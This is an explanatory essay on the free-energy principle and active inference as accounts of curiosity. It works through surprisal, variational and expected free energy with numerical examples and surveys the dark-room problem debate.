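# The free-energy principle as an account of curiosity

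## What do free energy, prediction error and world model mean?

The free-energy principle is a theory of how living things maintain themselves. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, introduced it in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain, and he and others have since extended it to cells, whole organisms and societies. Its central claim is that we can describe any system that persists in a changing environment as minimising a single quantity, variational free energy, which is high when sensory input fits badly with what the system expects. For a brain, this roughly means predicting sensory input and reducing the errors in those predictions. Supporters have applied the principle to perception, movement, learning, psychiatric illness and curiosity.

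Curiosity here means seeking information without an immediate external reward. A rat that explores an unfamiliar maze with no food in it is curious, and so is a person who reads an article about deep-sea worms for no practical reason. The information may or may not be useful later. For example, a rat that knows the maze will find food faster once there is some. The definition does not require any particular feeling.

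Curiosity seems hard to explain with the free-energy principle. A creature that only wants fewer prediction errors should keep to what it already predicts well, but curious creatures seek out what they predict poorly. Whether the principle can explain this depends largely on which error one means and which expectations one measures it against, so the terms need defining first.

### World models and surprisal

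A world model, or generative model, is an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world arise, change and produce observations. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. The rustle is the observation, o. The hidden state, s, is its cause, which for simplicity is either a predator or the wind.

The animal's model has two parts. The prior, p(s), is the probability of each state before any sound: 0.2 for a predator and 0.8 for wind. The likelihood, p(o | s), is the probability of a rustle given each state: 0.9 with a predator there and 0.3 with only wind. Multiplying them gives the joint probability of state and observation, p(o, s), which represents the whole model. The joint probability is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for a predator and a rustle, and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for wind and a rustle. The total probability of a rustle, p(o), is the sum of these, 0.42.

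Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, p(s | o), the probability of each state once the animal has heard the sound. For a predator it is 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. Wind is still more likely, but by much less than before.

Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of an observation's probability under the model, −ln p(o), measured in nats. The rustle has a surprisal of −ln 0.42 = 0.868 nats, and silence, with probability 0.58, has 0.545. An observation that the model treats as certain has a surprisal of zero. In *The free energy principle for action and perception*, Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) prefer "surprisal" to "surprise" because the quantity has nothing to do with the felt emotion. They give the example of a fish out of water, which is in a highly atypical situation for a fish regardless of what it feels.

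Entropy is average surprisal, H = −Σ p(o) ln p(o). For the animal listening to the grass, it is 0.680 nats. The entropy of a set of beliefs measures how unsure the believer is. The animal's uncertainty about predator versus wind rises from 0.500 nats before the rustle to 0.683 nats after it, so the rustle made the animal less certain even though it was informative.

One more tool is necessary, a way to measure how far apart two probability distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence does this by averaging the logarithm of their ratio:

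D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(s) ]

If the two distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere, its logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. Otherwise the divergence is positive. The divergence of the animal's posterior from its prior is 0.134 nats, which is one measure of how much the rustle changed the animal's beliefs.

### From surprisal to free energy

With two possible causes, anyone can work out surprisal on paper. Real scenes have vastly more, and computing p(o) means adding up the contributions of every combination of hidden states. The number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of states, and for continuous quantities the corresponding integral may have no exact solution. Statisticians get round this with variational inference, which replaces the sum with a search. The agent holds a belief distribution q(s) of some manageable form and adjusts it until a score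 is as low as possible. That score is variational free energy:

F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(o, s) ]

The formula contains only the agent's beliefs, its world model and the observation it has just made, so the agent has everything it needs to evaluate it. The connection with surprisal appears when one rewrites the joint probability p(o, s) as p(s | o) p(o). Because the beliefs q(s) add up to 1, the factor p(o) comes out of the sum:

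F = D( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ) − ln p(o)

The last term is surprisal. The divergence before it is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal, which makes it an upper bound on surprisal. The two are equal only when the agent's beliefs match the exact posterior.

If the animal ignores the rustle and keeps its prior beliefs, free energy is 0.984 nats. That is 0.117 above surprisal, and the difference is the divergence between its prior beliefs and the correct ones, the posterior. If the animal updates to the posterior, free energy falls to 0.868 nats, which equals surprisal and is the lowest value a change of belief can reach.

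Rewriting the joint probability the other way, as p(o | s) p(s), splits the same quantity into two competing parts:

F = D( q(s) ‖ p(s) ) − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s)

The divergence is complexity, or how far beliefs have moved from the prior. The sum after the minus sign is accuracy, the average log probability of the observation under the agent's beliefs. Free energy is low when accuracy is high and complexity is low. The figures below, rounded and in nats, are for three possible reactions to the rustle.

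| Belief that a predator is there | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the prior) | 0 | −0.984 | 0.984 |
| 0.43 (the exact posterior) | 0.134 | −0.733 | 0.868 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | 1.609 | −0.105 | 1.715 |

An animal that becomes certain a predator made a noise has the best available explanation of it, but its free energy is far higher than if it had ignored the noise. Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Free energy*, plot free energy against degree of belief for a similar problem, in which someone hears a meow and must decide whether the cat is in the kitchen or the bedroom. Complexity, which they call the penalty for overfitting, is lowest when the listener keeps the prior probability of 0.6 for the kitchen. The penalty for failing to explain the data is lowest at complete certainty. The sum of the two is lowest at 0.8, the same answer that Bayes' rule gives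 directly.

The term "free energy" comes from thermodynamics, where it means the part of a system's energy that can do work. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) explains that variational free energy has the same algebraic form, an energy term minus an entropy term, but a different motivation, which is to turn Bayes' rule into an optimisation problem. In machine learning, its negative is called the evidence lower bound, and engineers train generative models by maximising it. None of the mathematics so far is specific to brains or living things.

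An agent can lower free energy in three ways. It can revise its beliefs about the present scene (perception), revise the world model itself (learning), or act to change its input. Buckley and colleagues stress that perception alone doesn't change surprisal. Better beliefs give the agent a better estimate of its surprisal, but to reduce surprisal through its input, it has to act on the world.

After the animal hears the rustle and updates its beliefs correctly, its free energy is as low as that observation allows, but it is more uncertain than before. A curious animal would go and look. Variational free energy does not measure the benefit of looking, because it scores an observation already made. Active inference uses a separate quantity, expected free energy, to score future observations.

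### When free energy becomes prediction error

Prediction error is the mismatch between predicted and actual input. It does not appear in the rustle example because "predator" and "wind" are categories, so there is no predicted number to subtract from an observed one. Relating free energy to prediction error requires continuous quantities and assumptions about the shape of the distributions.

Buckley and colleagues set these assumptions out. The agent's belief is a narrow bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on a best guess μ. Its prior is also Gaussian, with mean m and variance w. Each observation is some function of the hidden state, g(μ), plus Gaussian noise of variance v. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a squared distance, so free energy turns into a sum of squares, up to terms that they treat as constant:

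F ≈ (o − g(μ))² / 2v + (μ − m)² / 2w + ½ ln (v w)

The first squared term is sensory prediction error, the difference between the sensory input and what the best guess predicts. The other is the difference between the best guess and the prior expectation. Each is divided by a variance, or equivalently multiplied by a precision, which is the inverse of variance and expresses confidence. A large mismatch from an unreliable sense may therefore count for less than a small one from a reliable sense. The logarithm at the end matters when the agent also learns the variances, because without it the agent could make all its errors negligible by treating everything as noise.

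A worked case comes from Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*. An animal judges the size of a food item from the light it reflects. It expects a size of 3, with variance 1. Brightness equals size squared, plus noise of variance 1, and the animal's eye registers a brightness of 2. If it holds to its expectation of 3, it predicts a brightness of 9, and the squared terms add up to 24.5. A guess of 1.41 removes the sensory error completely but strays from the prior, for a total of 1.26. The best compromise is a size of about 1.6, with a total of about 1.13, and Bogacz's simulation converges rapidly on that size by following the slope of the function. (Bogacz defines F with the opposite sign, so in that paper the animal maximises it.)

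This calculation appeals to neuroscientists partly because it is simple. Each adjustment of the guess depends only on the two weighted errors. Bogacz shows that a small network could perform it, with some nodes carrying the errors, another carrying the current guess, and the connection strengths storing the expected size and the variances.

With this simplification, as Buckley and colleagues observe, the brain represents only the most likely causes of its input and not the details of their distribution. One can still recover the width of a single bell curve from how steeply the errors rise around the best guess, but the approximation cannot represent a belief with two separate peaks. The animal in the grass has such a belief, because it is torn between two quite different explanations. This is a limitation for a theory of curiosity, since an agent has to keep track of what it does not know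 in order to find it out. The common slogan that the brain "minimises prediction error" therefore describes a special case of minimising free energy, in which the errors are weighted.

### Three claims that share the mathematics

Writers on this subject often run together three claims that can stand or fall separately.

The free-energy principle is a claim about systems that persist. *Five Fristonian Formulae*, a summary by Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025), presents it as a mathematical statement about systems that interact with their surroundings across a boundary, and extends it to organelles, organs and societies. Neither neurons nor curiosity is part of the statement. If the principle holds for everything from limpets to chimpanzees, it cannot by itself explain why chimpanzees explore so much more. That explanation has to come from the particular world model we attribute to each animal.

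Predictive processing is the empirical theory that brains work by predicting their input and reducing the errors of those predictions. Experimenters can look for error signals in the cortex, and failing to find them would not affect the free-energy principle. Buckley and colleagues make much the same distinction between the central theory and the "process theory" of what brain activity encodes and how it changes.

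Active inference is a modelling framework that treats perception, learning and action as forms of inference. A researcher writes down a world model for an agent, including the outcomes the agent expects to bring about, and derives the agent's behaviour from it. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, used an early version on the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to back away from its goal to gain the momentum to reach it. Their agents solved it without any notion of reward, value or utility, because the goal was built into the model as an expectation. Mann and colleagues point out that it is unusual for one probability distribution to represent both what an agent believes and what it prefers. If such a model fits behaviour well, that is evidence for the model, including its expectations, but only weak evidence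 for the free-energy principle.

Inconsistent usage adds to the confusion. Mann and colleagues apply "active inference" to the whole enterprise and treat the free-energy principle as its best-known tenet. They sort its claims into mathematical, empirical and general ones and examine how proponents use one kind to justify another. In the case of curiosity, a theorem about persisting systems could make a hypothesis about why children explore seem more certain than it is.

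Some of this entanglement is historical. In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that perception is an unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. He also originated the thermodynamic notion of free energy but, as Gottwald and Braun note, never connected the two ideas. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton, Radford Neal and Richard Zemel connected them in 1995 with the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that infers causes along one pathway, generates simulated input along another, and learns by lowering variational free energy. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a model of the visual cortex in which higher areas send predictions down and lower areas send errors back up. Friston combined these ideas, stated the free-energy principle with James Kilner and Lee Harrison in 2006, and in a 2010 review proposed it as a possible unified theory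 of the brain, arguing that organisms must resist a natural tendency to disorder. The rigorous mathematics came later. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, a doctoral thesis that Friston co-supervised, Da Costa (2023) recalls first encountering the principle as "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous underpinnings, and sets out to supply them.

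## Why would a prediction-error minimiser leave a dark room?

A dark, silent, empty room gives a brain almost nothing to predict wrongly. If an agent's only aim is to keep its prediction errors low, it could enter such a room, learn to expect darkness and silence, and stay there until it starved. Animals don't behave like this, and most people would find a few hours there hard to bear. The dark-room problem is to explain why. Either animals have some further aim, or staying in the room produces more prediction error than it seems to.

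The objection is about as old as the theory's account of action. In their 2009 mountain-car paper, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel report that friends and colleagues "invariably" raise it when they first meet the theory (quoted in *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, a LessWrong discussion).

The dark-room question combines two questions that Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) separate in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, namely why an agent avoids an impoverished environment and why it actively explores new ones. An animal could have a good reason to leave the room without being curious, such as walking straight to its usual feeding place and back. In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims (2017) makes much the same distinction and worries that a theory flexible enough to answer both questions may fit any behaviour.

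### Surprise relative to a model

Friston's main answer appears in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston argues that the objection rests on confusing the entropy of the sensory signals with their average surprisal. The entropy, H(s), depends only on the signals, and a dark room does make it low. Average surprisal, which he writes H(s | m), also depends on the model m that the agent uses to predict those signals, and it is the only one of the two that matters for free energy.

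A signal can have zero entropy and still have high surprisal under an animal's model. Suppose an animal checks its surroundings repeatedly and finds darkness every time. The signal never varies, so its entropy is zero. But if the animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01, each check has a surprisal of 4.61 nats. For a cave-dweller whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.99, the surprisal is 0.01 nats. Friston points out that such dark-room agents exist, namely troglophiles, animals that have evolved to live in caves. On this view, the rest of us would find a dark room surprising because we don't expect to be in one.

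This distinction shows that a dark room can surprise an agent, but not that it will keep doing so, because agents learn. Schwartenbeck and colleagues are therefore too quick to conclude from it that the dark-room problem is a mere misapprehension about the meaning of "surprise". Suppose the animal's expectation is weighted as if it came from 100 past checks, only one of them dark. If the animal keeps counting, 100 dark checks in a row raise the probability of darkness to about 0.5, and 1,000 raise it to 0.91, by which point the animal is used to the room and each check has a surprisal of less than 0.1 nats. For the animal to leave, at least one of its expectations has to persist despite the evidence.

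In the dialogue, Thornton raises a different difficulty. If agents have no substantive model and only track the frequencies of raw sensations, the theory predicts that they will go into the dark room. But if theorists may give agents any model they like, the problem disappears and the theory loses most of its content. To illustrate this, he imagines four camera robots filming a football match. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its image and responds in a way that minimises surprise by its own measure. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. Another does nothing, because it finds blobs normal. A third wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

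Friston replies that natural selection, or a robot designer, will favour whichever model has the lowest average free energy in the given environment. He accepts that this is tautological and says the tautology is deliberate. Dark-room agents can exist only where creatures can survive in dark rooms, just as fit organisms are the ones that survive. Clark is not fully satisfied, because comparing models requires a niche and an interval over which to average, and he sees nothing in the theory that fixes either. On the interval, Friston answers that an agent that minimises free energy at every moment also minimises the average. That holds only if the agent's current actions leave its later options unchanged, and exploration matters because it changes them.

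### Hunger

The obvious reason to leave the room is to eat, and Sims describes how predictive processing can accommodate this. The brain predicts signals from inside the body as well as from outside, including those that track blood sugar and hydration, and it expects them to stay within a healthy range. After a day in the dark, the signals from an empty stomach violate that expectation, even if nothing the person sees or hears is surprising. The critics thought the room was free of error because they had considered only the external senses.

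The philosopher Colin Klein writes that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it," a line the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone quote in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the short article that reopened the debate. Lying with his eyes shut, Klein could predict the course of his hunger perfectly well, because it would get worse until he died. An agent whose predictions follow the evidence will expect to be hungry, and hunger it expects produces no error. Hunger drives an agent out of the room only if the agent keeps predicting a full stomach while its stomach empties.

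But why would it keep predicting that? A thirsty person who predicts that she will drink can remove the error by finding water or by dropping the prediction, which may well be easier. One solution is to make certain predictions unrevisable, so that only action can satisfy them. "I drink when I am thirsty" might be one. Klein objects, as Sun and Firestone report, that people do revise this prediction. They go without water when they learn that the supply is unsafe, or when they are fasting for religious reasons or on hunger strike. A theorist can write these exceptions into the prediction, but nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals, and after enough additions the prediction just describes what people do.

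Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe a more general form of the difficulty. A prediction must persist despite contrary evidence to drive action, yet it must also change for the agent to learn that something is no longer worth doing. The traditional view associated with David Hume, on which beliefs describe the world and separate desires motivate action, easily explains such learning. A person who learns that the tap water is contaminated wants it less and can keep most of her other beliefs.

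Klein's argument is a strong objection to models in which an agent treats all its predictions alike. It does not rule out an agent that holds some predictions more firmly than others and can change how firmly it holds them, and defenders of the theory have pursued this option.

### Predictions about oneself

Friston's shortest reply, from 2013, is that a dark room is surprising because "we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". The agent is predicting its own habits, and it makes the prediction come true by leaving.

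Sun and Firestone grant that minimising prediction error would now make the agent leave. But they object that this explanation works too easily, and they compare it to an episode in the history of behaviourism. The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain all human behaviour by reinforcement. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves when alone and children imitate the sounds of cars, though nobody rewards them for it. Skinner called this self-reinforcement, meaning that people do these things because they find them rewarding. Chomsky replied that "reinforcement" then explains nothing, because one could say the same of anything a person does. Sun and Firestone argue that self-prediction has the same weakness. For example, it would explain why people dance by saying that they predict they won't stay still. This may well be false as a claim about what brains actually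 predict, and if it is true of every possible action, it is trivial.

Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, whom Sims quotes, raise related cases. If agents seek the states they are used to, a person who has been poor all her life should turn down a winning lottery ticket, and a wolf that suddenly finds plenty of deer should eat no more than usual. Sims suggests that a deeper expectation, of being fed or of acquiring resources, could outweigh the expectation of familiar states. This correctly predicts that the person would take the ticket, but the theorist has picked the deeper expectation already knowing that people accept lottery winnings. If people refused them, the theorist could appeal to the expectation of familiar states instead.

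The comparison with Skinner is fair wherever the only evidence that an animal holds a prediction is the behaviour the prediction is meant to explain. It would no longer be fair if researchers could measure an animal's expectations in one setting and use them to forecast its behaviour in another. Sun and Firestone's critics say the theory allows this.

### Optimistic predictions

Sun and Firestone's article drew two replies in the same journal in 2020. In one of them, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that self-predictions are not arbitrary, because an agent that acts on the world must be biased towards expecting good outcomes. During a famine, an animal will forage only if it keeps expecting adequate blood sugar instead of adjusting its expectations to the famine. They also cite the placebo effect, in which a confident expectation of pain relief changes responses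 as far down as the spinal cord. The size of the effect varies when experimenters manipulate subjects' confidence.

Van de Cruys and colleagues also use precision, or confidence, to answer Klein. Whether an agent changes the world or changes its mind depends on how much precision it gives the prediction relative to the evidence against it. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, a social or ideological expectation has temporarily acquired more precision than the bodily ones. A child who thinks of herself as a maths whiz and then does badly may lower her expectation, so that what functioned as a goal now functions as an ordinary belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues consider the account highly testable because, once researchers specify an organism, its niche and its initial expectations, everything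 else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

Revisable predictions are an improvement on fixed ones because the same expectation can drive action on one day and be revised on another. They also make the explanation depend heavily on the initial expectations.

In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone equip the dark room with a drip that supplies the right electrolytes, a thermostat, and equipment for every other bodily function. This "Homeostatic Room" meets all the animal's optimistic expectations about its body, so an agent with only those expectations should be content to stay there for good, though people probably would not be. A defender can add optimistic expectations of seeing friends and going on hikes, and the agent will then leave even this room.

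Their main objection is that optimism covertly reintroduces desires into a theory that claims to do without them. To be optimistic is roughly to predict that one will get what one wants. An optimistic ascetic predicts a day of solitary meditation and an optimistic glutton predicts a feast, and we can tell that both are optimists only because we know what each of them wants. They argue that defining optimism by what evolution favours doesn't help, because the ascetic has plainly not organised her life around evolutionary success. If optimistic predictions simply copy desires, the theory has renamed desires without explaining them.

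Sun and Firestone also describe predictions that we hope will prove false. Someone who knows herself well predicts that she will drink too much on a night out, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If people acted to make their predictions come true, she would drink all the more, and her friends, who now expect it too, would encourage her. Likewise, people who expect a stock-market crash do not try to cause one. Sun and Firestone consider two replies, that people don't know their own predictions, or that the real prediction is "I'll drink too much or I'll prevent it", and find serious drawbacks in both.

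The precision account offers a better answer than either. Its defenders can say that only some predictions produce action, especially precise ones about the agent's own movements, and that the woman's gloomy forecast is not one of them. But then something has to give high precision to "I stop after two drinks" and low precision to "I drink too much", although her experience supports the second, and whatever does this is doing the job of a desire.

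*The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) uses a simulated agent to argue that the paradox arises mainly from an assumption inherited from older theories of cognition, that agents should have accurate models of the world. An agent that models a dark room accurately has nothing left to correct. But if models exist to guide action, we should expect them to be wrong in useful ways, and an agent that persistently expects food and warmth has a good model for staying alive. This makes the agent's optimism look less ad hoc, though it doesn't explain which bias an agent will have. If accuracy doesn't determine what goes into the model, the obvious alternative is the agent's needs, which is close to Sun and Firestone's point.

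### Less error in the long run

In the other 2020 reply, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that an agent which must keep its errors low over a long series of actions needs to know how its world works. It should therefore explore, accepting more error now in return for less later. Their agent ranks its options by expected free energy, a score that improves with expected information gain.

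Suppose that an animal accumulates 1 nat of prediction error an hour if it stays in a familiar room. If it goes outside, it accumulates 3 nats in the first hour and, because it learns its surroundings, only 0.5 nats in each hour after that. Over four hours, staying produces less error than leaving (4 nats against 4.5). The totals are equal over five hours, and over six hours leaving produces less (5.5 nats against 6). An animal that always minimised its immediate error would never go out, and its average error would be higher in the long run.

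Sun and Firestone ask over what period minds like ours are supposed to minimise error. Phrases such as "long temporal horizons" don't specify whether that period is a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. In the example, lengthening the horizon from four hours to six reverses the prediction. Seth and colleagues can fairly reply that a modeller has to commit to a horizon and a formula before testing them, and that researchers have already used such models to predict where people will move their eyes. That makes particular models testable, but it doesn't settle which horizon the principle itself requires.

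Some behaviour seems hard to explain as minimising prediction error over any time horizon. Sun and Firestone mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip of a lifetime, though she has little time left to use what she learns. Klein raises the opposite case in an unpublished comment on the exchange, *Predictive Processing* (2020). When a lion is approaching, an answer that comes right only in the long run is no use. He adds that error-correcting systems tend to be slow, because when the error signal carries little information, the system needs many guesses to correct its model. Parents have the same difficulty when they try to find out what a fussy toddler will eat and the only feedback is "no".

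The long-run argument also fails if the room is perfectly predictable. In the example, the animal accumulated 1 nat of prediction error for each hour in the room. In a perfectly predictable room it would accumulate none, even over a lifetime, and learning outside can't bring the total below zero. An agent that only minimises its total future error therefore has no reason to leave. For it to leave, either the room must produce some error, for example because the agent expects to be fed and isn't, or the agent must value information for a reason other than the errors it prevents.

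Expected free energy provides the second of these by counting uncertainty about hidden states as well as error in the input. Friston and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, use a dark room to illustrate ambiguity, when observations carry no precise information about their causes. An animal in the room might think there is a 50% chance that a predator is there too. It sees black, exactly as it expected, so the surprisal is zero. But it would have seen black whether or not the predator was there, so its uncertainty about the predator stays at the maximum, 0.693 nats. In an interview, Friston says that the first thing we would do in a dark room is turn on the lights.

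This is the best reply in the debate because it distinguishes predictable input from knowledge of the world, which the original objection conflated. But it doesn't fully explain why the agent would leave the room. Once the lights are on and the agent sees that the room is bare, it has nothing more to learn inside, and it has a reason to leave only if its world model includes an outside that it is unsure about.

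### The spider in its den

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since posed the problem in terms of natural selection rather than the human mind. His *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* (2025) develops a case from his 2024 book *Living on Earth*. A male funnel-web spider spends almost all his life in a den, where he ambushes passing prey. He is safe and fed, so the reply that hunger would drive him out doesn't apply. But no female will come to the den, so to mate he has to go out into far less predictable surroundings. Staying in the den keeps surprise down but leaves him without offspring. In a mixed population, males who take chances will therefore prevail over males who always choose the less surprising option.

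Godfrey-Smith's other case is aimed at the long-run reply. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea in response to environmental cues, and fertilisation depends on other corals doing so at the same time. A coral never receives any sign of whether it timed its release well, and good timing doesn't make its later sensations any more predictable. One could say that the population registers the result, since genes for good timing spread, but he objects that "prediction" is then only a metaphor, and that the principle no longer constrains what any individual does.

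In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's textbook, the psychologist Lars-Gunnar Lundh (2026) takes up the book's dark-room argument. He answers that surprise is always relative to a model, that human models include a preference for light, and that agents accept short-term uncertainty to resolve it later. He concludes that the objection "obviously does not affect" the principle.

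This answer can be extended to the spider. Evolution may have given males an expectation of meeting females, so that after a while an empty den becomes surprising. But such an expectation would spread because the males who had it left more offspring, even if it exposed them to more surprise over their lives as a whole. Reproduction therefore explains why the male has the expectation that makes him leave, and lowering surprise is at most the means by which that expectation moves him.

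### Preferences and plans

According to Junker and colleagues, both sides in the 2020 exchange conflated two theories. In the older one, an agent has optimistic expectations and acts to remove the errors they cause. In the newer one, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, an agent compares policies by their expected free energy. Standard computer models of the newer kind store the agent's beliefs about how the world works and its preferred outcomes in separate tables. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. Defenders often call such preferences "prior beliefs", but in this literature any probability distribution is a belief, and whether it is also a desire depends on how the agent uses and updates it. By that test, the newer theory includes desires, so its supporters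 cannot claim both that it explains all action and that the mind contains only predictions.

Lundh, who defends the principle, nearly agrees. He doubts that a bacterium's preferences are beliefs about what is likely to happen, and he thinks the textbook recognises that values do not reduce to beliefs.

Even in the newer theory, whether the agent leaves the room depends on its preferences. Bruineberg and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, write that expected free energy "elegantly solves" the dark-room problem, but the reason they give is that humans do not expect to spend long periods in the dark, whereas a bat might. Friston gave the same answer in 2012. Planning ahead with the wrong preferences can lead the agent back to the room. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent whose designers gave it a preference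 for transitions that its world model treats as certain. When it followed the conventional rule of choosing actions with low expected free energy, it faced the dark-room problem again, and the designers avoided this by adjusting a scaling parameter.

Minimising present prediction error, then, does not explain why an agent would leave a dark room. Explaining this requires either built-in preferences that the room fails to satisfy or an objective that covers future outcomes and includes a value for gaining information. Preferences are enough to account for the hungry animal and the male spider. A preference for novelty could also explain why a well-fed animal would leave the Homeostatic Room, but its curiosity would then be just another built-in preference. Only the objective about the future is meant to derive curiosity from something else.

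## How does expected free energy make an agent seek information?

An agent uses expected free energy, G, to score a policy before knowing the outcome. A policy here is a sequence of actions, such as "look behind the bush, then run". A low score means the agent expects the policy to produce outcomes it prefers, provide information, or both.

### The planning cycle

*A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2025) describes the four stages of the cycle for an agent that acts in discrete steps.

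The agent first infers the present state. It takes its beliefs from the previous step, adjusts them for the likely effect of its last action, and updates them with the new observation using Bayes' rule.

It then rolls each policy forward. Its world model contains the probability of each next state given the present state and an action, so it can forecast the state one step ahead, then two, and so on. Call its beliefs about a future state under policy π q(s | π). The likelihood turns these into a forecast of what the agent will observe:

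q(o | π) = Σ p(o | s) q(s | π)

Next it computes G for every policy, usually by adding up a score for each future step. Finally it draws a policy at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores:

P(π) = exp(−G(π)) / Σ exp(−G(π′))

The sum runs over all available policies. Because of the minus sign, policies with lower G are more likely, and a policy whose G is 1 nat lower than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. (*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) omits the minus sign from one formula but includes it in the line before.) Many models also multiply G by a precision, γ. A high precision makes the agent choose the policy with the lowest G almost every time, and a low one makes its choices nearly random.

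The agent carries out only the first action of the chosen policy, then makes a new observation and chooses a policy again. The computation this requires grows quickly as policies get longer. With four possible actions, there are 16 policies of two actions and more than a million of ten, so Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, point to tree searches that concentrate on the promising ones.

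### Information gain and pragmatic value

The score for a single future step is

G(π) = Σ q(o, s | π) ln [ q(s | π) / ( q(s | o, π) C(o) ) ]

Like variational free energy, this expression divides beliefs about states by a joint probability of states and observations, but it differs in two ways. First, the agent has not made the observation yet, so it averages over all the observations it predicts. Second, the joint probability contains the preference prior, C(o), where an ordinary world model would have the predicted probability of the observation. The other factor in the joint probability, q(s | o, π), is what the agent would believe about the state after seeing o.

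The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the formula splits into two parts:

G(π) = − Σ q(o | π) D( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) − Σ q(o | π) ln C(o)

The first sum is information gain, the average distance between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. The second is pragmatic value, the average log probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences. Both carry a minus sign, so an agent that minimises G seeks more of each. This assumes the starting formula, and whether that formula follows from the free-energy principle is disputed.

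The averaging matters because a particular observation can leave an agent more uncertain, even though the expected information gain is never negative. The rustle in the grass raised the animal's uncertainty about the predator from 0.500 to 0.683 nats. Silence would have cut the probability of a predator to about 0.03 and the uncertainty to 0.150 nats. Weighted by how likely each sound is, the animal's expected uncertainty after listening is 0.374 nats, so listening has an expected information gain of 0.127 nats.

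Information gain also depends on what the agent already believes, so it isn't a fixed property of a place or an object. A signpost stops being informative once the agent has read it. An ordinary reward is different because a designer can attach it permanently to a state of the world.

### A worked example with a cue

Suppose that food is on the left or the right with equal probability, and an animal can consult one of three devices before it searches. One always points to the food, and another points to it 90% of the time. The third is a noise screen that shows "left" or "right" at random, and the animal knows this. Not looking scores 0, and consulting any device is 0.3 nats less preferred, perhaps because the animal has to walk to it.

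The animal starts with ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of uncertainty. The perfect cue removes all of it. The 90% cue leaves 0.325 nats, so the gain is 0.368 nats. The noise screen does not change the animal's beliefs.

| Option | Information gain | Pragmatic value | G | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cue | 0.693 | −0.3 | −0.393 | 0.35 |
| 90% cue | 0.368 | −0.3 | −0.068 | 0.25 |
| Noise screen | 0 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0.17 |
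| Not looking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |

The animal chooses the noise screen about one time in six, although it has nothing to gain there. These choices come from the randomness of the choice rule, not from curiosity. With a precision of 4, the perfect cue's share of choices rises to 0.65 and the screen's falls to 0.04.

G measures information and preference in the same unit, nats, so a gain of one nat in either has the same effect on G. If the walk added 0.8 nats to G, even the perfect cue would have a G of +0.107, and the animal would more often stay put. The theory fixes this equal weighting, but the modeller chooses how strong the preferences are. The same formula will therefore make an agent look very curious if its preferences are weak and hardly curious if they are strong.

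### Risk and ambiguity

There is another way to divide up the same score. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, q(s | π) / q(s | o, π), equals q(o | π) / p(o | s). Substituting this into the starting formula gives

G(π) = D( q(o | π) ‖ C(o) ) + Σ q(s | π) H[ p(o | s) ]

The divergence is called risk, and it measures how much the outcomes the agent predicts differ from those it prefers. The other term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty the agent would still have about its observations if it knew the state.

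To apply this to the cue example, we have to express the preferences as probabilities that add up to 1. These are 0.30 for each of the two readings and 0.40 for no reading. All three devices then have the same risk, 0.516 nats, and differ only in ambiguity, which is 0 for the perfect cue, 0.325 for the 90% cue and 0.693 for the noise screen. Not looking also has an ambiguity of 0, but its risk is 0.909. Every total is 0.909 higher than in the table, which doesn't change the choice.

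Not looking is riskier than consulting a cue, even though it leads to the outcome the animal likes best. Risk compares the whole distribution of outcomes expected under a policy with the distribution the animal prefers. Not looking always produces the same outcome, whereas the preferences cover three outcomes, so a policy with more varied results matches them better. The risk term therefore accounts for part of the animal's curiosity.

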